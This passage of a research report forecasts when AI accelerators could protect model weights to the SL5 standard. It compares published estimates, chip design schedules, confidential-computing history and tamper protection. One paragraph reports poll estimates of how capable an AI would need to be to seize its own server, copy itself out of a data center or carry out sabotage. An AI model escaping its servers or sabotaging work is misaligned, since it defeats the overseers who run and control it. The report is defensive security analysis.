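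*PAGE404* (2026) showed experimentally that on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which closely joins a CPU and a GPU, one customer could infer what another was running, even when Nvidia's partitioning feature kept them on separate parts of the GPU. Nvidia acknowledged the findings. A developer can avoid this by not sharing chips with strangers, and no SL5 site would share them. IAPS judges that present AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels in general, and that secret designs make this hard for outsiders to check.

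### Which gaps need a new chip

For a forecast, the type of repair matters more than the number of missing features. A vendor can send a firmware update to chips already in use, but adding circuits requires a new version of the chip, which takes years.

| Type of fix | Gaps it could close |
|---|---|
| Firmware and other software | Readable command labels and timing differences on the H100; checks on the sequence of operations; possibly GPU control of isolation and code checks on Blackwell |
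| New silicon | Link encryption on Hopper; isolation on chips built without it; weak memory encryption in host CPUs; circuits that leak through side channels |
| New packaging, together with new silicon | Detecting that someone has opened the package and erasing the secrets in time |

Firmware can only activate features that the chip's hardware already supports. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed a firmware version that enabled confidential mode on single Blackwell GPUs, which already had the circuits for it. Fused kernels belong in the same row because they are software that a developer could write.

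GPU control of isolation and code checks is the hardest requirement to classify as needing new firmware or new hardware. The H100 already has a security processor that sets up the protected memory, and separate engines that encrypt and decrypt data. New firmware might let the GPU itself fetch the key that decrypts the weights and reject programs that the developer has not signed. But checking every program could need faster circuits, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would because the design is closed. Thiergart and colleagues advise buyers to approach vendors before a chip's architecture is settled, which suggests that they don't expect a firmware update to be enough. Only the vendor could supply such an update, because the chip accepts only firmware that the vendor has signed.

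If the accelerator stopped trusting the host, interposer attacks on host memory would no longer expose the weights, and developers would not have to wait for Intel and AMD to redesign their memory encryption. With only a new CPU, the accelerator would still trust the host and so fall short of the standard.

Link encryption needs dedicated circuits because it has to keep up with traffic of terabytes per second, and Nvidia introduced it with a new generation of chips. Public descriptions of TPUs and Trainium don't show whether they contain unused circuits for isolation, so it is safer to assume that adding isolation would require new silicon.

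Tamper protection is the requirement that present accelerators are furthest from meeting. Sensors in the package would have to detect an intrusion and trigger circuits that erase the keys and weights, so the package and the silicon have to be designed together. The identity key is especially hard to protect because it is stored in fuses, which keep their contents when the power is off, and an attacker could open an unplugged chip. The protection must also let heat escape. Nvidia's B300 test ran with a limit of 1,100 watts per GPU, far more than the power drawn by the card-payment terminals that already use this kind of protection.

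## Reading the published estimates

Published estimates of how long it will take to protect AI models from state attackers range from six months to five years. Much of the spread arises because some authors estimated the time needed for a whole security program, some for a single site, and some for a prototype that would never enter a data center. None of the authors discussed here gives a date on which an accelerator able to resist such attackers will ship.

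The estimates also differ in purpose. Some are predictions, some are targets, and some are warnings. Someone who warns that a job may take five years often hopes that people will start sooner and finish faster.

### RAND's five years

The longest estimate comes from RAND, and its meaning has changed as people have repeated it. Jeffrey Ladish gave an early account in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, and used to work on Anthropic's security team. When he spoke, RAND had published only a ten-page interim report, dated 2023. He said that, according to RAND, some of the necessary research and development might take as long as five years. He added that he didn't know enough to judge the figure and invited his listeners to prove it wrong.

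In its final report of May 2024, RAND wrote that the measures needed to stop the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop, implement and deploy. In Ladish's version, the five years cover only research, so deployment might not have started by the end of them, whereas in RAND's the measures would already be in use. A machine-written summary on the web page of Ladish's talk changed the claim again by applying the five years of research to all of SL5 rather than to some of the work.

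RAND's examples of the measures it meant were physical limits on bandwidth, completely isolated networks, and its proposed hardened device for running models. It did not break the five-year figure down by measure. A device that limits bandwidth should be much quicker to develop than a new kind of accelerator, so five years could be too long for the first and too short for the second. RAND also gave no calculation for the figure, and the "e.g." suggests it was meant as an illustration.

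RAND's five-year estimate is best read as a warning. RAND doubted that anyone would do the work without outside encouragement, and it advised starting soon. Counting five years from the final report gives 2029, but that date assumes the work began when the report came out.

Ladish thought the obstacle was money and motivation. He believed SL5 required no new fundamental science, but guessed that it would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. A company that paid this when its competitors did not would fall behind them. He expected commercial incentives to take developers to SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not to SL5. If he is right, how long the work takes matters less than when a government or a group of companies decides to pay for it.

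### The SL5 Task Force's target

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in a May 2025 talk that its mission is to give American AI developers the option to deploy SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). This sets a target of May 2028.

She also said that the work needed to happen in one to two years, because human-level AI might be less than two years away. That timeline is a judgment about when developers would need the protection. She added that the effort was probably about three years late, but she thought it could still succeed.

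Taken literally, these remarks imply that the industry needed SL5 between May 2026 and May 2027 but would reach it three years later, between May 2029 and May 2030. The work would then take four to five years from the talk, which is close to RAND's figure. But Thiergart presented no schedule and probably meant "about three years late" more as an expression of urgency than as a measurement.

The Task Force's written goal is slightly looser. In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues aim for frontier AI infrastructure to be able to achieve this level of security by "2028/2029", and for a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. Both versions of the goal concern readiness, so the Task Force could meet its target with no site running at SL5, provided that developers had everything they needed to start.

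The readiness condition is hard to meet for the chip. A developer cannot add tamper protection to accelerators that lack it, so a six-month activation works only if the developer already owns qualifying accelerators or can get them in that time. In effect, the chips would have to be in production before anyone decided to use SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first version of the standard around requirements with long lead times. They warn that hardware security features "require years to develop", but do not estimate how many. In an appendix, they list as an open question whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available in time for deployment.

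The target date seems to reflect when the protection will be needed rather than an engineering schedule, so it provides little evidence about when a manufacturer can deliver that protection. The paper's main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

Thiergart also asked whether inference can continue at SL5 at all. If it can't, a developer could have the option of SL5 by 2028 but would have to stop serving customers from any model it protected at that level.

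### Twelve months in the AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed forecast comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how well the leading American and Chinese companies would protect their models at each stage of the scenario. He adapted RAND's levels, splitting them into one scale for the theft of weights and another for the theft of research secrets. His forecast on the scale for weights is as follows.

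| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US company | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Leading Chinese company | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |

Dean judged that American startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in late 2024, because about 1,000 employees could work with the weights. He thought Google might already be at level 3. He expected little change in 2025, because developers had more to gain from giving their staff broad access. He expected companies in both countries to reach level 3 in 2026, mainly by restricting the high-bandwidth connections out of their data centers.

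In the scenario, China then steals the leading American model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company strengthen its security. Dean estimated that going from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months with this help and with the work a top government priority. He expected China to reach level 5 a few months before the United States because it would already have moved its AI research into a single guarded zone.

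Dean's forecast has no step for designing, making or installing new chips. He mentions Nvidia's confidential computing only as something companies were probably relying on in 2024. For 2027, he describes isolated networks, strict limits on who can see what, and government support. He must therefore be assuming either that ordinary accelerators are good enough inside a site with these protections or that waiting for a new chip would not delay the work. If ordinary accelerators are good enough, his date could be right even if no qualifying accelerator ships until the 2030s.

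Dean's definition of level 5 makes this assumption easier to accept. It requires a company to have a 95% chance of defeating an OC5 attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months. RAND's definition of SL5 sets no time limit. A company that stopped every fast theft would meet Dean's definition even if an attacker could steal the whole model over six months. Dean's definition is stricter in another respect, since a site that stopped 70% of OC5 operations would not meet it but might meet RAND's.

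The two-month deadline matters because the models are large. Dean assumed that the leading model would take up 5 terabytes in December 2027, so a thief would have to move 2.5 terabytes a month to finish in time. RAND proposed a limit of 50 gigabytes a month for an isolated SL5 network, which would allow only 100 gigabytes out in two months, or 2% of the model. Under this definition, a working limit on outgoing data can make up for a chip's weak security, unless someone carries the weights out of the building.

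A two-month deadline makes sense in Dean's scenario, where models improve so fast that a stolen one soon loses its value. If progress is slower, a model that takes a year to steal may still be worth having, so the deadline makes less sense.

### The polls behind the forecast

Dean used two anonymous polls of security professionals, taken at events run by FAR.Labs, a research workspace in Berkeley. At a workshop in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants responded to three statements.

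| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
| If the government made AI security its top defense priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole frontier AI effort would take less than six months | 6 (22%) | 6 (22%) | 15 (56%) |

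Dean cites the last result as support for his 12-month figure, but it supports any longer period equally well. A participant would disagree with the statement whether they expected the work to take 12 months or five years.

The result can be reconciled with the Task Force's goal of activating SL5 within six months. The Task Force wants the buildings, staff and chips in place before the six months begin, while the poll didn't specify how much of this would exist when the government acted. Someone could reasonably think that six months is enough to activate a finished system but far too little to build one.

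In the second poll, held online in January 2025, ten participants gave a 41.5% chance that the Stargate cluster (OpenAI's large data center project) or one of similar size would meet SL5 standards before 2028. Dean moved his date to the end of 2027 because the scenario has faster AI progress and government involvement than the participants probably assumed. That adjustment is fair within a scenario, but the poll doesn't support quoting "SL5 by the end of 2027" as a general forecast, because the participants considered it less likely than not.

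Dean based his 12-month estimate on another question in the same poll. Participants gave a 32.8% chance that the US government would urgently intervene and raise security to SL5 within six months of discovering that China had stolen a highly capable hacking AI. Dean didn't show how he got from this to 12 months, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. If the chance of finishing is 32.8% in every six-month period, the chance of finishing within a year is 1 − 0.672², or about 55%, and the median is between 10 and 11 months.

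This calculation assumes that the work is as likely to finish in the first six months as in any later six. That assumption is poor for a project that depends on new silicon, which has almost no chance of finishing early because a manufacturer has to complete several long steps in order. The question also combined two uncertainties, since some participants may have doubted that the government would intervene and others that anyone could do the work in six months. If most of the doubt was about the government, the engineering estimate should be shorter than 12 months.

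The other questions in the January poll concern threats that remain even with a secure chip. Participants gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government selected staff to avoid this. They gave 31.7% for a Chinese project. They gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole a frontier American model in 2027.

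Three questions measured an AI's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a task takes five top human experts. Participants thought an AI in a data center at SL4 would need to handle tasks of about 271 days to take control of its own server and about 303 days to copy itself out. They also estimated that if China's AI could handle one-day tasks, an American AI would need to handle tasks of about 23 days for three months of sabotage to add a month to the United States' lead.

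Ten people are too few for the decimals to mean much. People who attend an AI security workshop are also likely to take the threat more seriously than their colleagues do. None of the questions was about accelerators, so a participant could have given a high probability for SL5 without considering whether suitable chips would exist.

### Development times for secure hardware

Two proposals from 2025 estimate more directly how long hardware work would take. Both appear in a collection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and both describe programs that would need funding before they could start.

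Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote that if American national security depended on protecting AI systems from other states tomorrow, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort over two to three years. Several US agencies would share the work, which includes auditing software, vetting staff, building prototype sites and developing hardware.

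This is shorter than the five years in the RAND report, but RAND's figure included deployment, whereas the sprint would give the country only the option of SL5. Nevo also assumed strong government coordination and that the eventual full-size data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars.

His goal for the hardware itself was modest: research on secure components should reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5, on a nine-level scale that runs from a basic idea to a system proven in use. At level 5, engineers have tested the technology in a realistic environment but do not yet have a product. His sprint could therefore meet this goal and still end with no qualifying accelerator on sale.

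The US government already has techniques for resisting tampering and controlling unintended emissions, but has kept some of them from industry because they are sensitive. Nevo also proposed paying to transfer these techniques into ordinary chip design. This could save years of research, although a method that protects a military device would still have to cope with an accelerator's heat.

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, come closest to estimating how long the missing feature will take. They want AI chips that can prove how their owners are using them, for example by confirming how much computing went into training a model. Each chip would have a second processor to check these claims and an enclosure that erases any secrets and disables the chip if it detects tampering. The same parts would help protect model weights, and the enclosure matches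 the tamper-protection threshold suggested earlier in this report.

Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that a three-year program costing about $30 million could bring the design to readiness level 5 or 6, a mature prototype that works in a realistic setting. Chip companies would then develop it into a product, dealing with energy use, speed and maintenance. Ammann and Dalrymple don't estimate how long that stage would take. They say chip companies are unlikely to develop the technology on their own, or at least not in time for the data centers of the next few years.

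A program that began in mid-2025 would deliver its prototype in mid-2028, and a manufacturer would then have to include the design in a commercial accelerator, so a qualifying accelerator would ship well after 2028. A large manufacturer could move faster by starting product design before the research was finished and by spending far more than $30 million. But Ammann and Dalrymple wanted the work to happen openly so that outsiders could check it for weaknesses. A manufacturer in a hurry might not work openly, which would leave independent testers with more to do after the chip shipped.

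### The estimates by milestone

The table sorts the estimates by the event they describe. The dates assume that each estimated period began when the author published or spoke, which is generous to the proposals.

| Event | Estimate | Implied date | Kind | Does it cover the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype of secure hardware | Ammann and Dalrymple: three years | 2028 | Proposal | Yes, up to a prototype |
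| Prototype of secure hardware | Nevo: readiness level 5 or higher after two to three years | 2027–2028 | Proposal | Yes, up to tested components |
| Qualifying design announced | None | – | – | – |
| First qualifying shipment | None; Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question | – | – | – |
| Independent testing passed | None | – | – | – |
| SL5 available as an option | Nevo: two to three years | 2027–2028 | Proposal | In part |
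| SL5 available as an option | Thiergart: three years | May 2028 | Target | Not separately |
| SL5 available as an option | Thiergart and colleagues: "2028/2029", then up to six months to activate | 2028–2029 | Target | Yes, as a requirement |
| SL5 needed | Thiergart: one to two years | May 2026–May 2027 | Warning | No |
| SL5-grade protection in use | Dean: about 12 months from level 3 | End of 2027 | Prediction within a scenario | No |
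| SL5-grade protection in use | January 2025 poll: 41.5% for one large cluster | Before 2028 | Prediction | No |
| Measures against top attackers deployed | RAND: "e.g., five years" | 2029 | Warning | As one of three examples |
| Most of the fleet replaced | None | – | – | – |

The milestones that matter most to a buyer, a first shipment and a passed test, have no estimates. The two estimates that concern hardware alone go only as far as a prototype, before a manufacturer has committed to anything. Averaging the dates in the table would give a result around 2028, but that would not be a forecast for the chip because the dates are for different events.

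### Why the numbers differ

The estimates disagree much less when they refer to the same event. Dean's estimate is 12 months and RAND's is five years. Dean starts from a company that has already reached level 3, leaves out new hardware and counts only fast thefts, while RAND starts from the situation in 2024 and includes the development of a device that did not yet exist. Dean also forecasts that the leading American company will take three years to go from its position in December 2024 to level 5, so with similar starting dates the gap shrinks from four years to about two.

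Much of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from how much effort they assume. Dean and Nevo both assume that the US government treats the work as a national priority. RAND gave its figure as a reason to begin the work, when no comparable commitment was in place. Ammann and Dalrymple assume a small, dedicated team, and the Task Force assumes that developers and chip companies cooperate voluntarily. Most of the people polled in November 2024 doubted that any developer would reach SL5 through voluntary cooperation.

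Companies' published plans at the time gave these estimates some support. Nevo noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical attacks much more likely. An estimate that assumes a national emergency is of little use for predicting what will happen without one, so the forecaster also needs to estimate how likely the emergency effort is and when it would take place.

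The estimates' assumptions about help from AI are the hardest to compare. In Dean's scenario, AI doubles the speed of AI research by the end of 2026 and multiplies it by 1,000 a year later. He still allows 12 months for level 5, which suggests he thinks some of the work cannot go much faster however good the AI becomes. The other estimates don't rely on this kind of help. Nevo expects AI to benefit both sides but thinks attackers may adopt it sooner, because defenders have to evaluate and approve a new tool before putting it into critical systems.

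AI that speeds up software work would bring forward the software tasks in SL5, such as finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but would help less with constructing a building or a factory. So a forecaster who expects very fast AI progress could accept Dean's date for a secured site and still expect the chip to arrive years later.

The estimates are also not fully independent. Nevo led the RAND report and then wrote the proposal for a sprint. Ladish had talked to people who wrote the RAND report, and Dean based his scale on the one in it. Thiergart referred to *AI 2027* when she explained why the work was urgent, and the SL5 Standard acknowledges Dalrymple's contribution. These people know the subject well, but they share sources and a belief that AI will soon need this protection. Agreement among several of them on a date around 2028 would therefore be weaker evidence than the same agreement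 among people who had worked separately, or among engineers who design accelerators.

### What has already come due

The earliest deadline came from RAND, which in May 2024 listed eight urgent measures for AI developers and considered most of them feasible within about a year if developers made them a priority. One was to protect weights with confidential computing, though RAND warned that this would be harder than the rest. Jain and colleagues reported in 2026 that most inference still ran without confidential computing. Suitable Nvidia chips were on sale throughout this period, so the delay came from operators who chose not to use the feature. A forecast for qualifying accelerators should allow for a similar delay in adoption.

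Thiergart's window for when the industry would need SL5 opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2027. No vendor is known to have announced a qualifying accelerator, so developers will almost certainly not have one before the window closes. That wouldn't make her estimate wrong, because she was estimating when the industry would need SL5. If she was right, developers already have to manage without the chip.

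Dean's forecast is harder to check. He put the leading American company at level 2.7 at the end of 2025 and at 3.3 in December 2026. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that a few were well behind. That fits his figures for 2025. But she pointed out that companies do not publish their levels, so the December 2026 figure can't be scored without an outside assessment.

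The estimate of 12 months to reach level 5 can't be checked yet and may never be properly tested. It depends on a theft in early 2027, its quick discovery and a government response. If these don't happen and no company reaches level 5 by the end of 2027, the forecast of events will have been wrong, but the estimate of how long the work takes could still be right.

The question about a Stargate-sized cluster has 13 months left. A "yes" would almost certainly require the judge to accept a site that uses ordinary accelerators, which RAND now thinks possible for inference with limited connections. The Task Force's original target, May 2028, is 17 months away. That target is for readiness, so the Task Force could claim to have met it with finished buildings, trained staff and a plan for the hardware. A forecaster who uses it should decide in advance whether the chips must also be in place.

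## Estimating the time to design and produce the chip

Forecasters can use the chip industry's schedules to estimate when the first qualifying accelerator will ship. A new accelerator takes two to five years to go from requirements to its first customers. Tamper protection will probably take four to eight years, because engineers first have to work out how to fit it around a chip that gives off a kilowatt or more of heat.

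### From requirements to volume production

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chip development into thirteen stages. In the first, planning, the company decides what the chip is for and sets targets for speed, power, size and cost. Architects then lay out the main blocks, give each one an area, and decide how much data has to flow between them. Engineers describe every circuit in a hardware language and check the description. The checking can take up to 70% of the project's effort.

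The company then freezes the design, after which engineers may fix bugs but can't add functions. They turn the design into a physical layout, run final checks and send the file to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory takes three to four months to make the wafers. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and each revised version, or respin, needs a new set of masks (the stencils used to print the circuits) costing tens of millions of dollars.

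Few companies publish how long each stage took. The best-documented recent case is Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024 and taped out in November 2025, about 16 months later. OpenAI (2026) reports nine months from initial design to tape-out. The two figures are consistent if hiring and early planning took the first seven months.

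Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* puts the usual time to tape-out at three to four years with more than 100 engineers. Synopsys sells chip design software and was promoting a customer that had needed only 18 months, so it had a reason to make the usual time sound long.

| Stage | Months | Can a security feature still enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture | 7–12 | Yes, including changes to data paths and packaging |
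| Detailed design, verification and layout, up to tape-out | 9–36 | Only before the freeze, and only if it fits the architecture |
| Making the first wafers | 3–4 | No |
| Packaging the first chips | 2–3 | No |
| Testing and respin | 3–7 per respin | Fixes and small additions |
| First shipment | 10–13 after tape-out | Firmware only |
| Volume production | Up to 25 after tape-out | Firmware only |

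The low figures in the first two rows are from Jalapeño. The high figures divide Synopsys' four years between the two rows, assuming that architecture takes one year. By late August 2026, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI had been working with physical chips for three months, so the first chips arrived about six months after tape-out. That is two or three months longer than the wafers alone require. A respin takes at least as long as another factory run, plus any testing beforehand.

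The last two rows combine two chips. Nvidia's Rubin taped out in October 2025 and was starting to reach customers ten months later. OpenAI plans to begin deploying Jalapeño 13 months after tape-out, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output to come at the end of 2027.

Adding these times gives 26 to 29 months from requirements to first shipment for a project as fast as Jalapeño, and 46 to 61 months for an ordinary one. If work started in December 2026, the chip would ship in the first half of 2029 on the fast schedule and between late 2030 and early 2032 on the ordinary one.

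Buyers then need time to get the chip working in their data centers. Meta's *The Need for Speed* (2025) reports that the company took about 20 months to put Nvidia's A100 into production after the chip became generally available. Meta cut this to four months for the H100 and one month for a chip of its own, mainly by running tasks in parallel and testing real workloads earlier.

The freeze is the formal deadline for adding a security feature, but the practical deadline for most of the SL5 requirements is the end of the architecture stage. Memory isolation changes how every request from the host reaches the chip's memory, and link encryption needs space beside each link, so Thiergart and colleagues tell buyers to engage vendors during architecture. A self-contained block is easier to add late. Only 20 to 30% of a typical large chip's design is custom work, and a vendor can license much of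 the rest, including encryption circuits, from specialist suppliers.

Respins offer a smaller opportunity to add features. OpenAI's second version of Jalapeño improved performance per watt by about 25% and recorded the chip's activity in more detail, so a respin can do more than fix bugs. But Wong and colleagues estimate that even a three-month delay would cost billions of dollars, which gives a vendor a strong reason to refuse late additions.

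### Several generations at once

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, speaks of an "annual cadence" in Signal Integrity Journal's *NVIDIA Kicks Off the Next Generation of AI With Rubin*, and Ellis (2025) reports in *Industry Hardware Panel* that AMD and other vendors also release new hardware every year. Each chip can still take longer than a year, because a company can develop several at once. If each chip takes four to five years, a company that releases one a year must have four or five in development at any time.

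OpenAI already overlaps its chip generations in this way. In August 2026, before OpenAI had deployed any Jalapeño chips, its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) described the second generation as "deep in development" and the third as taking shape.

The first accelerator that could fully accommodate a requirement raised today would therefore ship in late 2030. An accelerator due to ship in late 2027 should tape out around the end of 2026, so its design is already frozen. One due in late 2028 should tape out a year later, but on an ordinary schedule the vendor settled its architecture by 2025. The 2029 product is probably also closed to new requirements, or soon will be. A vendor that misses a design freeze by a month has to wait a year for the next generation.

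These dates assume that vendors have not already begun the work. Nvidia could have put device-controlled isolation into its 2028 chip without telling anyone except its largest customers. If a vendor publicly committed to including this feature, that would be good reason to make a forecast earlier by two years or more.

### The record of confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs

One security feature has a long enough public history to check these durations against.

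| Date | Event | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100 with confidential computing | 0 |
| October 2022 | Partners begin to offer H100 systems | 7 |
| July 2023 | Early access to the software | 16 |
| February 2024 | General release, for one GPU per protected virtual machine | 23 |
| September 2024 | Microsoft opens its confidential H100 service to all customers | 30 |
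| February 2025 | Eight-GPU mode for the H100, with unencrypted links | 35 |
| August 2025 | General release for Blackwell, again for one GPU | 41 |
| March 2026 | A provider reports encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs in production | 48 |
| August 2026 | Vera Rubin racks, designed to protect all 72 GPUs together, begin to ship | 53 |

An estimate that counts from 2022 leaves out security work done before the H100. According to NVIDIA, its Volta chips authenticated their firmware, and the next two generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and defenses against attacks that induce faults. Hopper, the H100's architecture, then added the root of trust and attested start-up.

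Software delayed confidential computing on the H100 more than the silicon did. Customers had chips with the necessary circuits for about nine months before NVIDIA offered early access and about 16 months before the general release, which NVIDIA (2024) documented in February. The company had to write new firmware, change its driver and build a service to check attestations. It also depended on the CPU makers, and in 2023 Intel had enabled its part only for selected customers. Microsoft's service, which Hande (2024) announced in *General Availability*, took another seven months. A year after that, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only two cloud providers, Microsoft and Google, had H100s with confidential computing in production.

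Encrypted links between GPUs are the clearest example of one requirement progressing from a first version to near completion. When NVIDIA extended protection to eight H100s, it removed encryption from the links between them to improve performance. Blackwell solved the speed problem with dedicated encryption circuits, but customers again had to wait for software. In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited Blackwell's confidential mode to one GPU, though it called the limit temporary.

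In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer reported that turning on confidential mode for eight GPUs made the links between them disappear. Nvidia promised support in a later release, and the customer eventually confirmed that encryption worked with driver version 590. By April 2026, Nvidia's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* listed the multi-GPU mode. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) reports its use in production, but this is Corvex's own claim.

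Link encryption thus took four years from Nvidia's first confidential GPU to working protection for eight GPUs, and two years from the announcement of the generation that had the necessary circuits. Within months, Nvidia announced protection for a full rack, which CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) covered in January. The racks were starting to ship by August, but customers may not be able to use the rack-wide mode yet, because the software came late on the two earlier generations.

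A feature counts toward the first-shipment milestone only if it works, so a forecaster should allow for this lag. Adding up to 16 months lengthens the fast schedule from 26–29 months to as many as 45, and the ordinary one from 46–61 to as many as 77. Sixteen months may be too pessimistic for a later generation, since Nvidia now has most of the software. But link encryption was easy in one respect, because engineers already knew how to encrypt data on a wire, so other features could take longer.

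### Tamper protection at a kilowatt or more

In a typical hardware security module or payment terminal, a mesh of fine conductors surrounds the circuit board. If a drill or blade cuts the mesh, a sensor detects the change in its electrical properties and the device wipes its keys. A small battery keeps the sensor running while the device is unplugged. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) also describes a method that fills an enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect.

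These devices produce little heat, so a manufacturer can seal them in resin, but an accelerator sealed this way would overheat. OpenAI's comparison lists power ratings of 1,200 and 1,400 watts for two Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues give 900 to 1,150 watts for each compute die in Rubin, and 1,800 watts for a lower-power version of the whole package. A metal plate pressed against the chip has to carry this heat away. A mesh between the plate and the chip would slow the heat transfer, but a gap in the mesh would give an attacker a way in.

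Engineers could make the cooling plate part of the barrier and detect its removal, but pipes, thick power cables and data links would still have to pass through the boundary. The package also expands and shrinks as the workload changes, which shifts the sensors' readings. Engineers would have to make the alarm sensitive enough to catch a careful attacker without making it so sensitive that it destroys working chips.

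In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, one false alarm per thousand chips a year would disable about two chips a week, and each loss could interrupt a job running on thousands of others. Technicians would also need a way to replace a leaking pipe without triggering the erasure, but a bribed technician could exploit any procedure that suspends the alarm for repairs.

Manufacturing yield also falls, because the vendor would install at least some of the sensors after joining expensive compute dies to expensive memory, and a faulty sensor could waste the whole package. Factories also need to look inside failed chips to learn why they failed. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the same inspection methods help attackers, so a vendor that blocks these methods will find its own defects harder to diagnose.

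Erasing the weights may be easier than detecting the intrusion. Jalapeño's memory can move 15.4 terabytes a second, so a chip with that speed could overwrite 300 gigabytes in about 20 milliseconds. Even at a kilowatt, this would take only 20 joules, which a capacitor can hold. Overwriting the memory would not erase the identity key, which is stored in fuses. One research approach instead derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damaging the enclosure changes these variations and makes the key unrecoverable, so the protection works even without a battery.

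Researchers haven't tested such methods extensively on high-performance chips, and O'Gara and colleagues expect such testing to be difficult unless the chip designers cooperate. Ammann and Dalrymple allow three years to reach a prototype. If a vendor waited for the prototype and then followed an ordinary schedule, it would ship its first chips after about seven to eight years (82 to 97 months). If it began designing the product halfway through the research and worked as fast as OpenAI did, it would need 44 to 47 months. On the faster schedule, work that starts now would lead to a first shipment in the second half of 2030, without allowing for late software.

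A vendor with a larger budget might produce a prototype in less than three years, and classified techniques could help if the government released them. Otherwise, when the first qualifying accelerator ships will depend on how long tamper protection takes, since the other four requirements can fit into an earlier design.

### Possible shortcuts

The savings below are estimates, measured against an ordinary schedule. They can't simply be added together, because several shortcuts remove the same months.

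| Shortcut | Months it could save | What it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware changes | 30–52 | Tamper protection, and any feature without existing circuits |
| Companion security chip | 15–33 | Memory isolation and code verification inside the accelerator; tamper protection |
| Enclosure around a board or rack | 34–49 | Memory isolation, code verification and any missing link encryption |
| Custom chip for a large buyer | 20–32 | Tamper protection, unless the buyer develops it as well |
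| AI-assisted design | 6–12 | Tamper protection; factory time stays the same |

Firmware is the fastest option where the circuits already exist, as they may for device-controlled isolation on Blackwell. The H100's software took 9 to 16 months after the first systems, compared with 46 to 61 months for an ordinary new chip. But firmware can't repair a flaw in the circuits. ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data* describes GATEBLEED, an attack that uses the way accelerators switch off parts of themselves to save power to reveal whether a model was trained on a particular piece of data. The researchers tested it on an accelerator built into an Intel server CPU and warned that a redesign could take years to reach users. In the meantime, software defenses would reduce speed and increase energy use.

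A vendor can design a small security processor, used as a companion chip, faster than a leading accelerator. Neuchips, a Synopsys customer, taped out a moderately large chip in 18 months with about 30 engineers, so a companion chip might ship after 28 to 31 months. It could hold the identity key, answer attestation requests and decrypt incoming weights. But the unencrypted weights would then have to travel to the accelerator, and an attacker could tap that connection or connect the accelerator to something else. Ammann and Dalrymple avoid this by building an interlock into the accelerator's data path, but changing the accelerator removes most of the time saved.

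A protected enclosure around a server or rack could work with existing chips. If the research took three years and turning it into a product took one more, the enclosure would be ready in 48 months, compared with 82 to 97 months for a protected package that follows the research. It would save no time over the fastest package schedule. An enclosure would also cover the host's memory, where current interposer attacks take place.

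The SL5 Standard already calls for shielded racks, but the shielding only blocks emissions and does not erase anything. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at 1,800 watts each gives off about 130 kilowatts of heat, so large coolant pipes would have to cross the barrier. If the enclosure also triggered erasure, one false alarm could disable every chip inside. A forecaster also has to decide whether such an enclosure counts. An assessor might accept one under the standard, but it would fail a stricter test that requires opening the chip's own package to trigger the erasure.

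A developer that designs its own accelerator can write security into the requirements without having to persuade a vendor. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their own designs and that Anthropic is looking to start an in-house effort. Jalapeño reached tape-out 20 to 32 months sooner than Synopsys' typical project, but it may not be typical of custom chips, since successful projects get more coverage. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's and Microsoft's programs have yet to succeed despite starting much earlier.

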